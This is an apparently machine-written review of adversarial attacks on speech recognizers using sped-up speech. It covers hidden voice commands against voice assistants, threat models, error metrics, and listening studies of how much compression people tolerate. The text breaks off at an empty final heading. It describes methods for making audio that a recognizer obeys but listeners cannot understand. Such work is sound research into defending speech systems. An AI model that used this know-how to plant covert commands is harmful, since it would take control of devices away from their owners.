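# Adversarial attacks on automatic speech recognition using time-compressed speech

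## How recognizers work, how speech is sped up, and what a hidden voice command is

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software turns recorded speech into text. Dictation programs, captioning services and voice assistants such as Amazon Alexa depend on it, so its mistakes affect them too. An adversarial attack causes such mistakes on purpose. A small group of these attacks uses time-compressed speech, which software has shortened, usually without changing its pitch. At two or three times the normal rate, both people and recognizers get words wrong, but not always the same words. An attacker can therefore look for a recording that sounds like gibberish or a harmless sentence to a listener but that a recognizer transcribes as a command. *CommanderGabble* (Zhang, Yang and Fang, 2021) respelled commands as other words and synthesized them at high speed. The Time-Scale Modification Adversarial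 Example (TSMAE) of 2024 changes only the speed of parts of a recording.

### From sound to text

A speech recognizer first removes frequencies outside the range of the human voice and stretches with too little energy, since these are unlikely to be speech. Carlini, Mishra and colleagues point out in *Hidden Voice Commands* that other sounds still get through if they are loud enough and in the right frequency band, which is why an attack recording can sound like noise and still pass the filter.

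The software splits the remaining audio into short overlapping frames, usually 20 to 25 milliseconds long, over which the sound hardly changes. From each frame it computes acoustic features, a short list of numbers describing how the energy is spread across frequencies. For years the standard choice was mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs). *Cocaine Noodles* (Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues) describes how they are computed. The software takes the Fourier transform of the frame, adds up the power in bands spaced on the mel scale (which follows human hearing, so the bands are wider at high frequencies), takes the logarithm of each band's power, and applies a discrete cosine transform. CMU Sphinx, an open-source recognizer, keeps 13 of the resulting numbers per frame and adds their first and second rates of change, for 39 in all. This process discards information, so two recordings that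 sound quite different to a person can have nearly the same features. The earliest hidden commands exploited this.

An acoustic model then estimates how probable each phoneme is. A phoneme is the smallest unit of sound that distinguishes one word from another, so changing the first phoneme of "cat" can turn it into "bat". Phonemes group into syllables, which normally have a vowel at the centre and may have consonants on either side. "Me" is consonant-vowel, "up" is vowel-consonant, and "cat" is consonant-vowel-consonant, or CVC. ARPABET, a notation for American English, represents 39 phonemes in plain letters, writing "open" as OW P AH N.

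Finally, a language model estimates which word is likely to come next. The recognizer outputs the text that best fits both the audio and these estimates, so it has a good chance of recognizing a blurred "door" after "open the".

Newer recognizers merge most of this. Whisper, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, built at OpenAI, is a single neural network that learned from 680,000 hours of audio and transcripts. Only the feature step survives in recognizable form: Whisper takes a 25-millisecond window every 10 milliseconds and measures the energy in 80 mel bands. (Later versions use 128, according to *DiCoW* (2025), a study that adapts Whisper to follow one chosen speaker.) Thirty seconds of audio thus become 3,000 frames. An encoder halves these to 1,500 positions and turns them into internal representations, h, and a decoder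 writes the text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. *Improving Rare-Word Recognition of Whisper in Zero-Shot Settings* (2025) writes the decoder's step as

p_i = P(y_i | y_<i, h, c)

where p_i is the probability distribution for the next token y_i, y_<i is the text so far, and c is a handful of prompt tokens that set such things as the language and the task. There is no separate phoneme stage and no separate language model. Radford and colleagues call the decoder an "audio-conditional language model", and its guesses can outrun the audio. Early Whisper models wrote plausible but almost always wrong names for speakers, because many training transcripts contained names, until the developers fine-tuned the behaviour away. For an attacker this presumably cuts both ways: context can pull a garbled command back to the intended words, or off to some other likely sentence.

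A recognizer takes frames at the same rate however fast the speech is, so a sped-up phoneme spans fewer of them. Carlini and colleagues estimate that a phoneme in normal speech might last about a dozen frames. It would last six at a playback rate of 2.0× (half the time) and four at 3.0×. With Whisper's 10-millisecond step, the same phoneme at 3.0× would cover two encoder positions. This gives the recognizer little information about the phoneme, though it can also use the neighbouring sounds and the preceding words.

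### Four ways to get fast speech

A recording at 2.0× can come from four quite different procedures, and a result for one does not automatically carry over to another.

The crudest way to speed up speech is resampling, which plays the recording faster. Every frequency rises by the same factor as the speed, so at 2.0× the voice goes up an octave. *Time Scale Modification*, a page in DSPRelated's online books, adds that the speaker's head seems to shrink, the "munchkinization" effect. If a recognizer fails on such audio, the pitch and the shifted vowels may be as much to blame as the speed.

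Time-scale modification avoids this by changing the duration of speech without changing its frequencies. The simplest method is overlap-add. *Epoch-Synchronous Overlap-Add (ESOLA) for Time- and Pitch-Scale Modification of Speech Signals* (2018) describes how the software cuts the signal into overlapping frames that start S_a samples apart, then places the same frames S_s = αS_a samples apart and adds them where they overlap. With α = 0.5, frames that started every 20 milliseconds start every 10, and the speech takes half as long. The pitch within each frame stays the same, but the vibrations of one frame can fall out of step with those of the next, which damages the pitch where they join. To prevent this, synchronous overlap-add (SOLA) slides each frame into alignment with the previous one before adding it.

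The phase vocoder works on frequencies instead. It takes the Fourier transform of each overlapping frame, which gives a strength and a phase (the position within the cycle) for every frequency. It then corrects the phases so that each tone continues smoothly when the frames move closer together or further apart. Tones that were in step can fall out of step, which produces a smeared, reverberant quality that Laroche and Dolson, in *Phase-Vocoder*, call "phasiness". Their remedy locks the phases around each spectral peak to the phase of the peak. According to *Phase Vocoder Done Right* (2022), even the improved version fails on percussive sounds and other abrupt events, which are common in speech because a "t" or a "p" is a small burst. Two recordings at the same nominal rate can therefore differ in the very consonants that a recognizer needs, so "2.0×" alone does not fully describe how an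 experiment altered the speech.

Either method can change the speed of different parts of a recording by different amounts. *The Overview of Segmental Durations Modification Algorithms on Speech Signal Characteristics* (2025) describes software that lets the user draw a curve that sets how much to stretch or compress the speech at each point in any portion of the signal.

Many speech synthesizers can also speed up speech through a rate setting. Google's text-to-speech service, which Zhang and colleagues used to make their attack recordings, accepts values from 0.25× to 4.0×, where 1.0× is normal speed. They report the setting but not how the service produces faster speech, which could be by imitating a faster talker or by compressing finished audio.

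The tongue and jaw can only move so quickly, and a person talking fast drops some phonemes, blurs others and shortens sounds unevenly. Uniform compression keeps every phoneme and only shortens it. Zhang and colleagues motivate their attack partly by these limits of human articulation, which is a little odd because the attack uses synthesized speech. Research on naturally fast speech is relevant background, but it does not measure the attack itself.

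### Counting errors

The usual yardstick is the word error rate (WER). Line up the recognizer's output with the correct text, count the words substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I), and divide by the number of words in the correct text (N):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Zhang and colleagues give the example of "enable toll" heard as "in a bot". Two words have changed and one is extra, so S = 2, D = 0, I = 1 and N = 2, and the WER is 3/2 = 1.5. The WER can exceed 1 because of insertions. The workshop slides *Evaluating Fast Speech Based Adversarial Audio Attack* (Zhang, Yang and Fang, 2021) use the example of "The cat sat on the mat" heard as "The cat sat bat", which has two deletions and one substitution over six words, for a WER of 0.5.

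The phoneme error rate (PER) is the same calculation over phonemes, so it penalizes near misses less. If "enable toll" (EH N EY B AH L T OW L in ARPABET) is transcribed as "in a bot" (IH N AH B AA T), every word is wrong, but three of the nine phonemes are correct. The errors are three substitutions and three deletions, which give a PER of 6/9, or about 0.67.

Both measures can mislead about how well speech was understood. Radford and colleagues found that WER counts harmless formatting differences as errors, and that standardizing the text first cut the rate by up to half on some datasets. The problem is worse for hidden commands. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a listener hears "turn on airplane mode" and writes "activate airplane functionality". The WER is 0.75, which suggests that the command was well disguised, even though the listener understood it perfectly.

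### Hidden voice commands

A hidden voice command is audio that a recognizer takes for a command but a human listener does not. The idea goes back to 2015, when Vaidya and colleagues named their paper after a phrase that Google Now, Android's assistant at the time, often mistook for "OK Google". They assumed that the attacker can play sound near a phone that is listening for commands but knows little about its recognizer, and that the phone's owner is not looking at the screen. The owner may hear a noise but should not recognize it as a command. The researchers computed the MFCCs of a spoken command with coarse settings and turned them back into sound, which kept roughly what a recognizer uses and lost much of what a person uses. Two of them each went through about 500 candidates, and together they picked 105 for listeners to judge. The recordings they finally selected all worked on a Samsung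 phone with speakers about 30 centimetres away. More than 95% of listeners transcribed the clean "OK Google" perfectly, while the median transcription of the mangled version had as many phoneme errors as the phrase has phonemes, by the researchers' count. The recordings were hand-picked, and the tests used one phone in a fairly quiet room.

A year later Carlini and colleagues repeated the attack with background noise and got more mixed results. Phones carried out 60% of the mangled commands, against 85% of the clean ones, and listeners understood 41%, against 81%. Mangling did not disguise "Call 911", which listeners still understood 94% of the time. The same paper also describes a much stronger attack, on CMU Sphinx, for someone who knows the recognizer's internals. An algorithm built the waveform from scratch with as few frames per phoneme as it could, aiming for four instead of the usual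 dozen or so. The researchers reasoned that a sound's length matters little to Sphinx's statistical model but does matter to people. Played through a loudspeaker half a metre from the microphone, one such command worked in 82 of 100 attempts, and the researchers judged one of 377 listener transcriptions correct. Cutting twelve frames to four is about the same compression as playing speech at 3.0×, so this is an early hint that shortening sounds hinders people more than recognizers, though the algorithm also altered much else in the sound. Both papers and the software tested in them are now dated.

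The threat models from that period are still in use, and they differ in three ways, the first of which is how the audio reaches the recognizer. In an over-the-wire attack, the recognizer receives the audio as a file, such as WAV or FLAC. In an over-the-air attack, a loudspeaker plays the audio and a microphone picks it up, so the room, noise and equipment affect the signal. Carlini and colleagues made white-box recordings that Sphinx accepted as files but at first could not transcribe from a loudspeaker. They fixed this by playing and re-recording the sound while constructing it, which took about 32 hours for one command.

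Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the recognizer's algorithms and parameters, while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs. A black-box attacker can usually keep submitting recordings to the same service until one works, and the victim hears only that one. Recent papers apply both approaches to newer targets. *Black-Box Universal Adversarial Attack on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Reif, Bonasera and colleagues, 2025) uses evolutionary strategies, a form of guided trial and error, against recognizers for maritime radio. *Decoding Deception* (2025) uses the Fast Gradient Sign Method, which needs a model's gradients (how its error responds to each small change in the input) to add faint noise.

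Attacks also differ in their goal. A targeted attack seeks one chosen output, such as "open the door", while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong output. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) trains short snippets of sound to suppress part of Whisper's transcript, which shows that an attack need not produce a command. Untargeted errors are easy to cause with speed, because almost any recording played fast enough will be transcribed wrongly. A hidden voice command has to be targeted, and the listener must not recognize it as a command, so a high error rate on fast speech is by itself little evidence of whether such a command is possible.

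Several kinds of test provide evidence on that question. Listening experiments measure how fast speech can get before people can no longer understand it, and whether they understand the attack recordings. Laboratory tests measure how recognizers handle similar changes of speed. File tests on commercial services check whether an attack recording produces the target command, and loudspeaker tests check whether it still does when played across a room or in a car. Defence tests check whether a service could detect the attack recording.

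## Listening experiments: how speed affects human understanding

Psychologists were studying time-compressed speech well before anyone used it to attack a recognizer. In a typical experiment, listeners hear each compressed sentence once over headphones, repeat or type what they heard, and are scored on the share of words they get right. Most of the experiments below used the same compression method, pitch-synchronous overlap-add (PSOLA), a version of overlap-add that cuts its frames in step with the vibrations of the voice, so the choice of software probably doesn't explain why their results differ.

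### How recognition falls with speed

Recognition stays close to perfect as speech gets faster, then drops. *The "inverted-U" of cognitive effort across speech rates holds for simple but not complex sentence structures* (2025) tested ten levels of compression and found that recall followed an S-shaped curve. Recall was worst when sentences lasted a tenth of their original duration, improved with less compression, and then levelled off.

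The point where the drop begins is harder to identify. Ghitza (2014), in *Behavioral evidence for the role of cortical θ oscillations*, summarizes earlier work, including Foulke and Sticht's review and Dupoux and Green's experiments, as showing flawless performance at moderate speeds and a sharp deterioration above about 3.0×, with more than half the words wrong. Accuracy fell more gradually in his own experiment, in which eight American college students heard seven-digit strings, spoken like phone numbers, and typed the last four digits. They scored 99% at 2.0×, 96% at 3.0× and 91% at 4.0×, and accuracy collapsed only at 5.0×. Ghitza puts the turning point at 3.0×, but the exact location is partly a matter of judgement because the three-point loss before it and the five-point loss after it were both statistically significant.

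Digits are about the easiest material to understand, since there are only eleven possible words (counting "O" for zero). In *On the Possible Role of Brain Rhythms in Speech Perception* (Ghitza and Greenberg, 2009), listeners heard 96 synthesized sentences whose meaning didn't help them guess the next word, and at 3.0× they got fewer than half the words right. A command like "open the door" is presumably between the two in difficulty, since the phrase is familiar but the listener may have no reason to expect it.

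Everyday sentences can remain intelligible under much more compression if the talker starts slowly. Gransier, Peeters and Wouters (2023), in *The importance of temporal-fine structure to perceive time-compressed speech*, tested 14 adults aged 20 to 25 who reported normal hearing, using clearly spoken Dutch sentences such as "The airplane crashed". At 2.5×, the listeners repeated 99.8% of the keywords correctly. At about 6×, they averaged 41.9%, but individual scores ranged from 12.5% to 84.4%. Some of that spread is chance, because each list had only ten sentences.

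### Syllables per second

Playback rate alone is a poor measure of how fast speech is, because people talk at different speeds to begin with. Researchers often count syllables per second instead. According to Greenberg (2022), in *Speech, Rhythm, and the Brain*, syllables in American English last about 200 milliseconds on average, or five per second, and range from about 100 to 330 milliseconds.

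If someone speaks at 4 syllables per second and an attacker plays the recording at 2.5× speed, it runs at 10 syllables per second, or 100 milliseconds per syllable. That is slightly over the limit Ghitza proposes for what listeners can reliably take in, which is about 9 syllables per second, or one every 110 milliseconds or so. The Dutch sentences ran at only 6.6 syllables per second after the same 2.5× compression, well under the limit, because the talker had started at about 2.5.

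Other studies cited by Gransier and colleagues found that young listeners with normal hearing still understood half of the speech at rates of 11 to 16 syllables per second. This doesn't directly contradict Ghitza, because his limit is the rate at which accuracy starts to fall, while the higher figures are the rates at which it has fallen to half. So at 10 syllables per second, a young listener would probably miss some words but still follow much of the sentence.

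The table converts these figures into playback rates for talkers who start at different speeds.

| Normal speed (syllables per second) | Reaches 9 per second (Ghitza's limit) | Reaches 11 per second (half understood, low estimate) | Reaches 16 per second (half understood, high estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3.6× | 4.4× | 6.4× |
| 3 | 3.0× | 3.7× | 5.3× |
| 4 | 2.3× | 2.8× | 4.0× |
| 5 | 1.8× | 2.2× | 3.2× |

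These are rough guides because they assume that the same limits hold for different languages and kinds of sentences. Ghitza predicts that a faster talker would reach the limit at a lower playback rate, but his experiment used only one speaker, a man who averaged about 3 syllables per second.

### Putting silence into compressed speech

Understanding may break down because compression leaves too little acoustic detail in each sound. Greenberg gives the duration of a single speech sound as roughly 50 to 150 milliseconds, which shrinks to between 17 and 50 at 3.0×. It could also be that the sounds are still identifiable but the syllables arrive faster than the brain can package them.

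Ghitza and Greenberg found a way to separate the effect of missing acoustic detail from the effect of timing. They compressed sentences to a third of their original duration, cut the result into 40-millisecond pieces, and put a silence of 0 to 160 milliseconds after each piece. The silences added no acoustic detail and changed only when each piece arrived. If missing detail were the whole problem, the silences should not have helped.

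When speech was compressed to a third of its original length with no silences added, listeners got about half the words wrong. *The theta-syllable* (Ghitza, 2013) reports that inserting silences of 20 to 120 milliseconds between 40-millisecond pieces of the compressed speech restored intelligibility considerably, with the fewest errors at 80 milliseconds. Each piece contains 120 milliseconds of the original speech, so adding 80 milliseconds of silence returns the sentence to its original length. The syllables then come at their normal pace, although the sounds inside them are still three times as fast as in the original. Errors rose again with silences of 160 milliseconds, which made the sentence longer than the original. They also rose when the silences averaged 80 milliseconds but varied in length.

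Their explanation involves theta oscillations, an electrical rhythm in the brain that repeats several times a second. They suggest that this rhythm locks onto syllables and marks out the stretches of sound that the brain decodes together. When syllables arrive too fast for the rhythm to keep up, the brain divides the speech in the wrong places.

In the 2014 digit experiment, Ghitza compressed the digits by factors of 4 to 8, sent the speech in 9 packets per second with silence between them, and varied how much speech each packet held. At every compression factor, accuracy held up until a packet contained more than about 330 milliseconds of the original speech, the length of this speaker's average syllable. At 8×, one such packet lasted about 41 milliseconds and was followed by 69 milliseconds of silence. Listeners therefore heard 330 milliseconds of speech every 110 milliseconds, which is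 still 3.0× overall. The silences let listeners understand heavily compressed speech but did not raise the overall speed they could follow. When Ghitza sent the same packets faster, at 12 to 21 per second, accuracy fell.

There are reasons to be cautious about the brain-rhythm explanation. Ghitza recorded what people typed and did not measure their brain activity, so the link to theta rests on a match between his limit of 9 syllables per second and the top of the theta range. The match is less striking because papers define that range differently. Greenberg gives it as 3 to 8 cycles per second, Gransier and colleagues give it as 4 to 10, and the 2009 paper puts "high theta" at 6 to 12. Greenberg also reports that, in several studies of brain recordings, comprehension was most closely associated with the faster beta rhythm, while theta reflected the talker's speaking rate.

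The phonetician Fred Cummins objected that real speech isn't regular enough for an oscillator to follow. Ghitza replied in *The theta-syllable* that the oscillators in his model can speed up and slow down with the speech. That is a reasonable answer, but it makes it a little harder to explain why unequal silences hurt comprehension. Ghitza's 2012 paper, *On the Role of Theta-Driven Syllabic Parsing in Decoding Speech*, gives some separate support for the importance of syllable rhythm. He made speech hard to understand by flattening the rises and falls in loudness that normally mark syllables, then found that adding back information about the syllable rhythm alone markedly improved comprehension.

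Gransier and colleagues showed that acoustic detail matters too. They took their 6× sentences, which ran at 15.6 syllables per second, and inserted 100 milliseconds of silence after every syllable, which brought the rate down to 6.1. Keyword scores rose by about 23 points on average, although a few listeners did worse. This left them far below the 99.8% that the same people had scored at 6.6 syllables per second with milder compression. The syllable rates were nearly equal, so most of the remaining gap presumably comes from the damage to the sounds themselves. (The silences also make the speech choppy, which may cost something.)

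The researchers then removed detail with a vocoder, which splits speech into frequency bands, keeps only the changes in each band's loudness, and fills the bands with noise. With 16 bands, the silences improved scores by about 16 points. With 8 bands, the gain was only 5 points, since extra time helps little when the sounds no longer contain enough detail to recognize.

Silence might also help for reasons that don't involve brain rhythms. Gransier and colleagues point to older work by Massaro, who found that people had trouble telling short vowels apart when less than about 80 to 160 milliseconds of silence separated them. A pause might let the listener finish processing one sound before the next arrives. Alternatively, the brain may use sudden rises in loudness as landmarks, and silences may make them clear again. Gransier and colleagues think there is only limited evidence for any of these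 mechanisms.

Whatever the mechanism, people seem to have trouble with fast speech both because acoustic detail is missing and because syllables arrive too quickly. Missing detail is also a problem for a recognizer, but the speed of the syllables is mainly a problem for people, because a recognizer can spend as long as it needs on a recording. If missing detail were the only cause, there would be much less reason to expect a speed that an attack could use, where the recognizer still gets the words but a listener doesn't.

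### Practice, context and differences between listeners

People quickly get better at understanding compressed speech. Adank and Janse (2009), in *Perceptual learning of time-compressed and natural fast speech*, report Dupoux and Green's finding that listeners can adapt to speech at 38% of its original duration (about 2.6 times the original speed) within 10 to 20 sentences, although they understand very little at first. Longer training helps further. In Banai and Lavner's *Perceptual Learning of Time-Compressed Speech* (2012), listeners who had five practice sessions between two tests improved significantly more than listeners who had none. *Rapid but specific perceptual learning partially explains individual differences in the recognition of challenging speech* (2022) found that even the quick early gains lasted, though they were as specific to the practised material as gains from longer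 training.

Ghitza's eight listeners attended ten two-hour sessions and had to pass a training round before each test, so they were very used to the task when they scored 96% at 3.0×. Someone who hears a single sped-up command without warning would probably do worse. An attacker who keeps playing commands in the same voice would give the victim practice at understanding them.

A short command also offers little context. Greenberg describes 1960s experiments in which Pickett and Pollack cut excerpts from ordinary speech and found that listeners needed about a second, or several consecutive words, to recognize the words reliably. "Open the door" has four syllables and lasts about 0.8 seconds at an average American pace, or 0.27 seconds at 3.0×. Ghitza scored only the last four digits of each string partly so that listeners could settle into the rhythm first, but listeners have no time to do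 that with a command this short.

Age lowers the speed that people can follow, and Gransier and colleagues note that hearing loss is only part of the reason. *Speech Perception in Older Adults* compressed sentences to 45% of their length for participants with milder hearing loss and to 50% for those with more severe loss, to minimize the effect of hearing on the results. These are playback rates of only 2.2× and 2.0×. People with cochlear implants also have more trouble with fast speech, since the implants convey mainly changes in loudness and little of the fine detail. Some of the variation is related to cognition rather than hearing. *Relationships Between Auditory Processing and Cognitive Abilities in Adults*, a systematic review, found a significant relationship between working memory and understanding compressed speech in eight of 13 tests, and between mental processing speed and understanding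 compressed speech in five of seven.

Compressed speech is harder to understand in a second language, according to Banai and Lavner, and second-language listeners can be sensitive to much subtler changes in timing. In *Covertly improving intelligibility with data-driven adaptations of speech timing*, Tuttösí, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked people to distinguish words like "peel" and "pill" at the end of a short sentence. French speakers recognized "peel" 76.8% of the time in the unaltered recording. Speeding up the earlier part of the sentence and slowing down the part around the word raised this to 98.4%, and the opposite change cut it to 43.2%. Native English speakers were unaffected in clear audio, but they too began to rely on the timing when listening conditions were poor. People also judged uniformly slowed speech to be clearer even though they made more mistakes with it, so asking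 listeners how clear a recording sounds is a poor substitute for checking which words they understood.

Some blind people use screen readers at very high speeds. They may hear fast synthetic speech for hours every day, far more practice than any of these experiments provided, so some of them can probably follow recordings that a typical sighted listener can't. They are also likely to be familiar with the kind of synthesized voice that CommanderGabble uses.

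### Compressed speech is easier than fast talking

Most people know fast speech from fast talkers, which can give them the wrong impression of compressed speech. People in a hurry blur and drop sounds, and they shorten vowels more than consonants and unstressed syllables more than stressed ones. *Word perception in fast speech* (Janse, 2004) describes a study in which Dutch speakers under pressure to talk very fast reached 10.5 syllables per second. They cut stressed syllables to 65% of their normal duration and unstressed syllables to 45%, and their speech was rather slurred.

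Janse compared time-compressed speech with naturally fast speech. A speaker with a clear style read news sentences at 6.1 syllables per second, then at 8.5 while trying to stay intelligible. Janse evenly compressed the normal readings to match the speed of the fast ones and asked 30 students to press a button when they heard a word beginning with a particular consonant. They took 572 milliseconds on average with the compressed speech and 624 with the naturally fast speech. A third version, which copied the uneven timing of the fast reading but kept the careful pronunciation, averaged 600, which was not statistically different from either of the others. All three versions were easy to understand, so the slower responses to naturally fast speech show extra effort, not a failure to recognize the words. Listeners also preferred the compressed speech to the naturally fast speech.

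Janse reports an earlier experiment in which speech compressed to about 3.0× was less intelligible when it imitated a fast talker's timing than when it was compressed evenly. Adank and Janse had 42 Dutch speakers judge whether sentences like "Tomatoes have strong teeth" were true. Hearing compressed sentences first helped them with naturally fast ones, but not the reverse. Listeners improved on naturally fast speech but never did as well as on compressed speech.

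An attacker who simply compresses a carefully pronounced command is at a disadvantage, because every consonant is still there to help the listener. The bigger difficulty is that the speed at which speech becomes unintelligible varies between listeners. A playback rate of 2.5× might confuse an older person with hearing loss, while a practised young listener could follow a slow talker at 4× or more. If nobody in the room is to understand the command, the attacker has to play it too fast for the best listener there, and the recognizer may also fail to transcribe it at that speed.

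## Laboratory tests of recognizers on fast speech

A recognizer that takes a frame every 10 milliseconds gets eight frames from an 80-millisecond vowel. At 2.5× speed, the vowel lasts 32 milliseconds and the recognizer gets about three. Each frame is also more likely to contain parts of two phonemes, because it is computed from a fixed 25-millisecond window, which now covers 62.5 milliseconds of the original speech. A "t" burst that originally lasted 20 milliseconds now lasts 8 and shares its frame with the sounds on either side.

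Fast speech therefore means fewer frames per phoneme and more blur within each frame. Cho, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Stride-k Subsampling*, tested something close to having fewer frames without the blur, although they aimed to reduce Whisper's computation, not to study fast speech. Whisper's opening layers turn the frames into positions 20 milliseconds apart, each of which draws on about 65 milliseconds of sound. The researchers dropped some of these positions before the main part of the encoder and ran the model without retraining it. On clean read speech, keeping every second position raised the largest model's WER only from 4.31% to 4.63%. Keeping every third raised it to 16.20%, probably because positions 60 milliseconds apart share only 5 milliseconds of sound, while positions 40 milliseconds apart share 25. Smaller models lost more accuracy, and keeping every second position raised the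 smallest one's WER from 8.86% to 21.23%.

The sound behind each position still ran at normal speed, so this is only an analogy for fast speech. It suggests that a large model still has enough positions per phoneme at 2.0× and that a small one may not. At 3.0× even the large model probably has too few, before accounting for any blurring. Dropping two out of three positions did much less harm after the encoder had finished (4.69%), presumably because the encoder had already spread information across neighbouring positions. But speeding up a recording removes detail before it reaches the encoder, so the result from dropping positions earlier is the better guide.

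### Dropped, swapped and merged phonemes

According to Zhang and colleagues, recognizers distort the phonemes of fast speech in three ways. They omit some (reduction), swap some for similar ones (replacement), and regroup phonemes from neighbouring syllables into new syllables (coalescence). Coalescence happens because the recognizer can't reliably tell the silence between words from the silence within them. In their main example, someone says "Open the door" quickly and Google Assistant transcribes it as "Oh panda our". The table lines up the phonemes.

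| Spoken word | open | open | open | open | the | the | door | door | door |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken phoneme | OW | P | AH | N | DH | AH | D | AO | R |
| Phoneme in the output | OW | P | AE | N | D | AH | (none) | AW | ER |
| Word in the output | oh | panda | panda | panda | panda | panda | (none) | our | our |

Every word is wrong, so the WER is 1.0, but four of the nine phonemes are unchanged. The D of "door" is missing and four other phonemes have changed into similar ones, so the PER is 5/9, or about 0.56. The bottom row shows the coalescence, with three phonemes of "panda" coming from "open" and two from "the".

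The speaker in this example was a person talking in a hurry, though, and may not have pronounced the D. The example is therefore better evidence about fast talking than about the synthesized speech that the attack uses.

TSMAE used a far larger sample. It varied the speed of 100,000 audio clips and sorted the resulting errors into deletions, substitutions and insertions. The first two are much the same as Zhang and colleagues' reduction and replacement. Insertion isn't on their list, perhaps because they studied only fast speech, while TSMAE also slows parts of a recording down, which leaves room for the recognizer to add sounds that nobody made. TSMAE has no category for coalescence because its categories count edits and ignore where one word ends and the next begins. Coalescence may be the most useful of these errors to an attacker, because if word boundaries shift at high speed, the recognizer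 might transcribe a phrase as a command.

The TSMAE developers also checked which part of the recognizer caused the errors. They took 1,000 speed-altered clips of "take a picture" and compared the correct text with the acoustic model's raw output and with the final text from the language model. The comparisons fell into five cases. In one, the acoustic model got the command right and the language model introduced an error. The developers concluded that errors build up from both parts.

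So a recognizer can extract every phoneme from a fast recording and still output a different sentence. This would be hard to check on Whisper, which has no separate acoustic model. An attacker needs both a speed that leaves enough acoustic detail and a phrase that the language model won't "correct" into something else. The attacker can only find out whether the language model will change a phrase by testing it.

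### The CVC test

Zhang and colleagues planned to build their attack phrases from syllables that recognizers still pick up at high speed, and they expected consonant-vowel-consonant (CVC) syllables to do best. To test this, they drew 100 words at random from a list of Amazon Alexa commands, half with a CVC sequence in their phonemes and half without. "Broadcast" has two (R AO D and K AE S), while "answer" (AE N S ER) has none. They generated each word with Google's text-to-speech service at 1.0×, 1.5×, 2.0×, 2.5× and 3.0×, and sent the files to Alexa's speech recognition service. Then they repeated the test with Google's recognizer.

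Words with a CVC sequence had a higher pass rate at the faster speeds on both services. Zhang and colleagues say that this demonstrates "convincingly" that recognizers handle such words better. That claim is too strong, because a word passed if the service returned any text at all. If Alexa had transcribed "cat" as "panda", that would have been a pass. The test measures whether the service detected something it took for speech, which is much easier than recognizing the word.

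Word length could also explain the result. A word needs at least three phonemes to contain a CVC sequence, while words without one can be as short as "me" or "up". About 84% of the 456 different words in the Alexa list contain a CVC sequence, which leaves roughly 74 that don't, and the researchers used 50 of those. Many of them were probably very short. At 3.0× a one-syllable word may last less than a tenth of a second, and a service could easily discard that as a click. In that case, the longer words passed because of their length rather than their syllable structure.

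Comparing words of equal length would help separate the two explanations. "Open" and "answer", for example, both have two syllables and four phonemes, but only "open" contains a CVC sequence (P AH N). A better test would use many such pairs and count only correct transcriptions. For now, the CVC result is a reasonable hunch to build an attack on, and the attack's success rate is better evidence of whether the hunch was good.

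### Where recognizers and listeners differ

In *Successes and critical failures of neural networks in capturing human-like speech recognition*, Adolfi, Bowers and Poeppel (2022) set out to compare recognizers with people. They tested four neural recognizers (DeepSpeech, wav2vec 2.0, Silero and fairseq-s2t) on recordings at 40 speeds, from a quarter of normal speed to four times normal speed. All four were trained on LibriSpeech, a large collection of audiobook readings, and recognized about 80% of words correctly at normal speed.

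The recognizers made more errors when speech was compressed or stretched, and errors rose faster with compression. Earlier listening experiments had found the same asymmetry in people, whose performance falls away by a factor of three or four.

This suggests that speed alone may not hide a command, since no speed will work if both curves fall in the same place. But Adolfi and colleagues compared the curves by eye and were looking for the same general shape. Two curves with the same shape can still fall at different speeds, such as 2.5× and 3.0×, and that gap could be enough for an attacker. Their compression method might also have shifted the machine curve. It altered the spectrogram and rebuilt the waveform from it, which can leave artefacts that the PSOLA recordings in most of the listening experiments wouldn't have.

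When pauses inserted into compressed speech bring the syllables back to their normal pace, people can understand much of what they had missed. The researchers inserted silences in the same way, but none of the four networks improved. Their errors increased as the silences got longer, even when the recording was back to its original length. This held for every combination of compression and segment length tested.

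Adolfi and colleagues suggest that the networks lack something that brains have, such as an internal rhythm that locks onto syllables, and they doubt that more training or bigger models would supply it. A more mundane explanation is that none of these networks had been trained on speech with silent gaps. The researchers also found that performance varied widely across models when silence replaced part of the signal, so gaps alone can impair recognition. Whisper, which was trained on hundreds of times more audio than the roughly thousand hours in LibriSpeech, might cope better.

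On either explanation, the result fits the idea that the pace of the syllables is mainly a problem for people.

In *Time Shuffle* (AAAI 2026), Deng, Ye and colleagues found more evidence that recognizers depend on very short stretches of sound. They cut audio into pieces, shuffled the pieces, and report that models kept 83.7% of their original accuracy across three tasks. But those tasks included checking a speaker's identity and spotting single keywords, where word order hardly matters. For speech recognition, they shuffled only within phonemes. When they cut each phoneme into three, wav2vec 2.0 kept 81% of its accuracy, Conformer 77%, and CRDNN 54%. Even the 81% sounds better than it is, because wav2vec 2.0's WER rose tenfold, from 2% to 20%.

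Still, recognizing four words in five from audio with scrambled phonemes is impressive. Deng and colleagues say that people can no longer understand such audio because the scrambling breaks the continuity inside each phoneme. If so, an attacker could exploit the difference between what recognizers and people understand. But broken continuity may not be enough to make speech unintelligible. Adolfi and colleagues cite experiments in which listeners understood speech perfectly when every stretch of 5 to 50 milliseconds was played backwards. A third of an 80-millisecond phoneme is about 27 milliseconds, so people may tolerate this kind of scrambling as well. Checking this would require playing the recordings to listeners.

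Tuttösí and colleagues tested people and Whisper on the same sentences. They built a speech synthesizer that slows down only around words that non-native listeners tend to confuse, such as "peel" (which people hear as "pill"). In sentences with two such words, this cut French speakers' error rate from 24.3% to 15.2%. It barely helped Whisper, but making every sound in the sentence 1.6 times as long reduced Whisper's error rate on the difficult words from 21.4% to 16.4%.

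Slowing the speech also changed the kinds of mistakes Whisper made. In the unslowed sentences, 28.6% of its errors were words outside the expected pair, such as "peak" for "peel". In each of the slowed versions, the share was around 70%. The researchers conclude that Whisper doesn't use duration the way people do. The evidence is fairly thin, since the benefit of slowing everything was statistically significant only for sentences with one difficult word, and barely so (p = 0.043). The unslowed speech was also only a third faster than the synthesizer's default, much slower than the speech used in attacks. But if the finding holds up, changing the timing of part of a sentence can alter what a person hears without altering Whisper's output in the same way.

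### How much speed current recognizers tolerate

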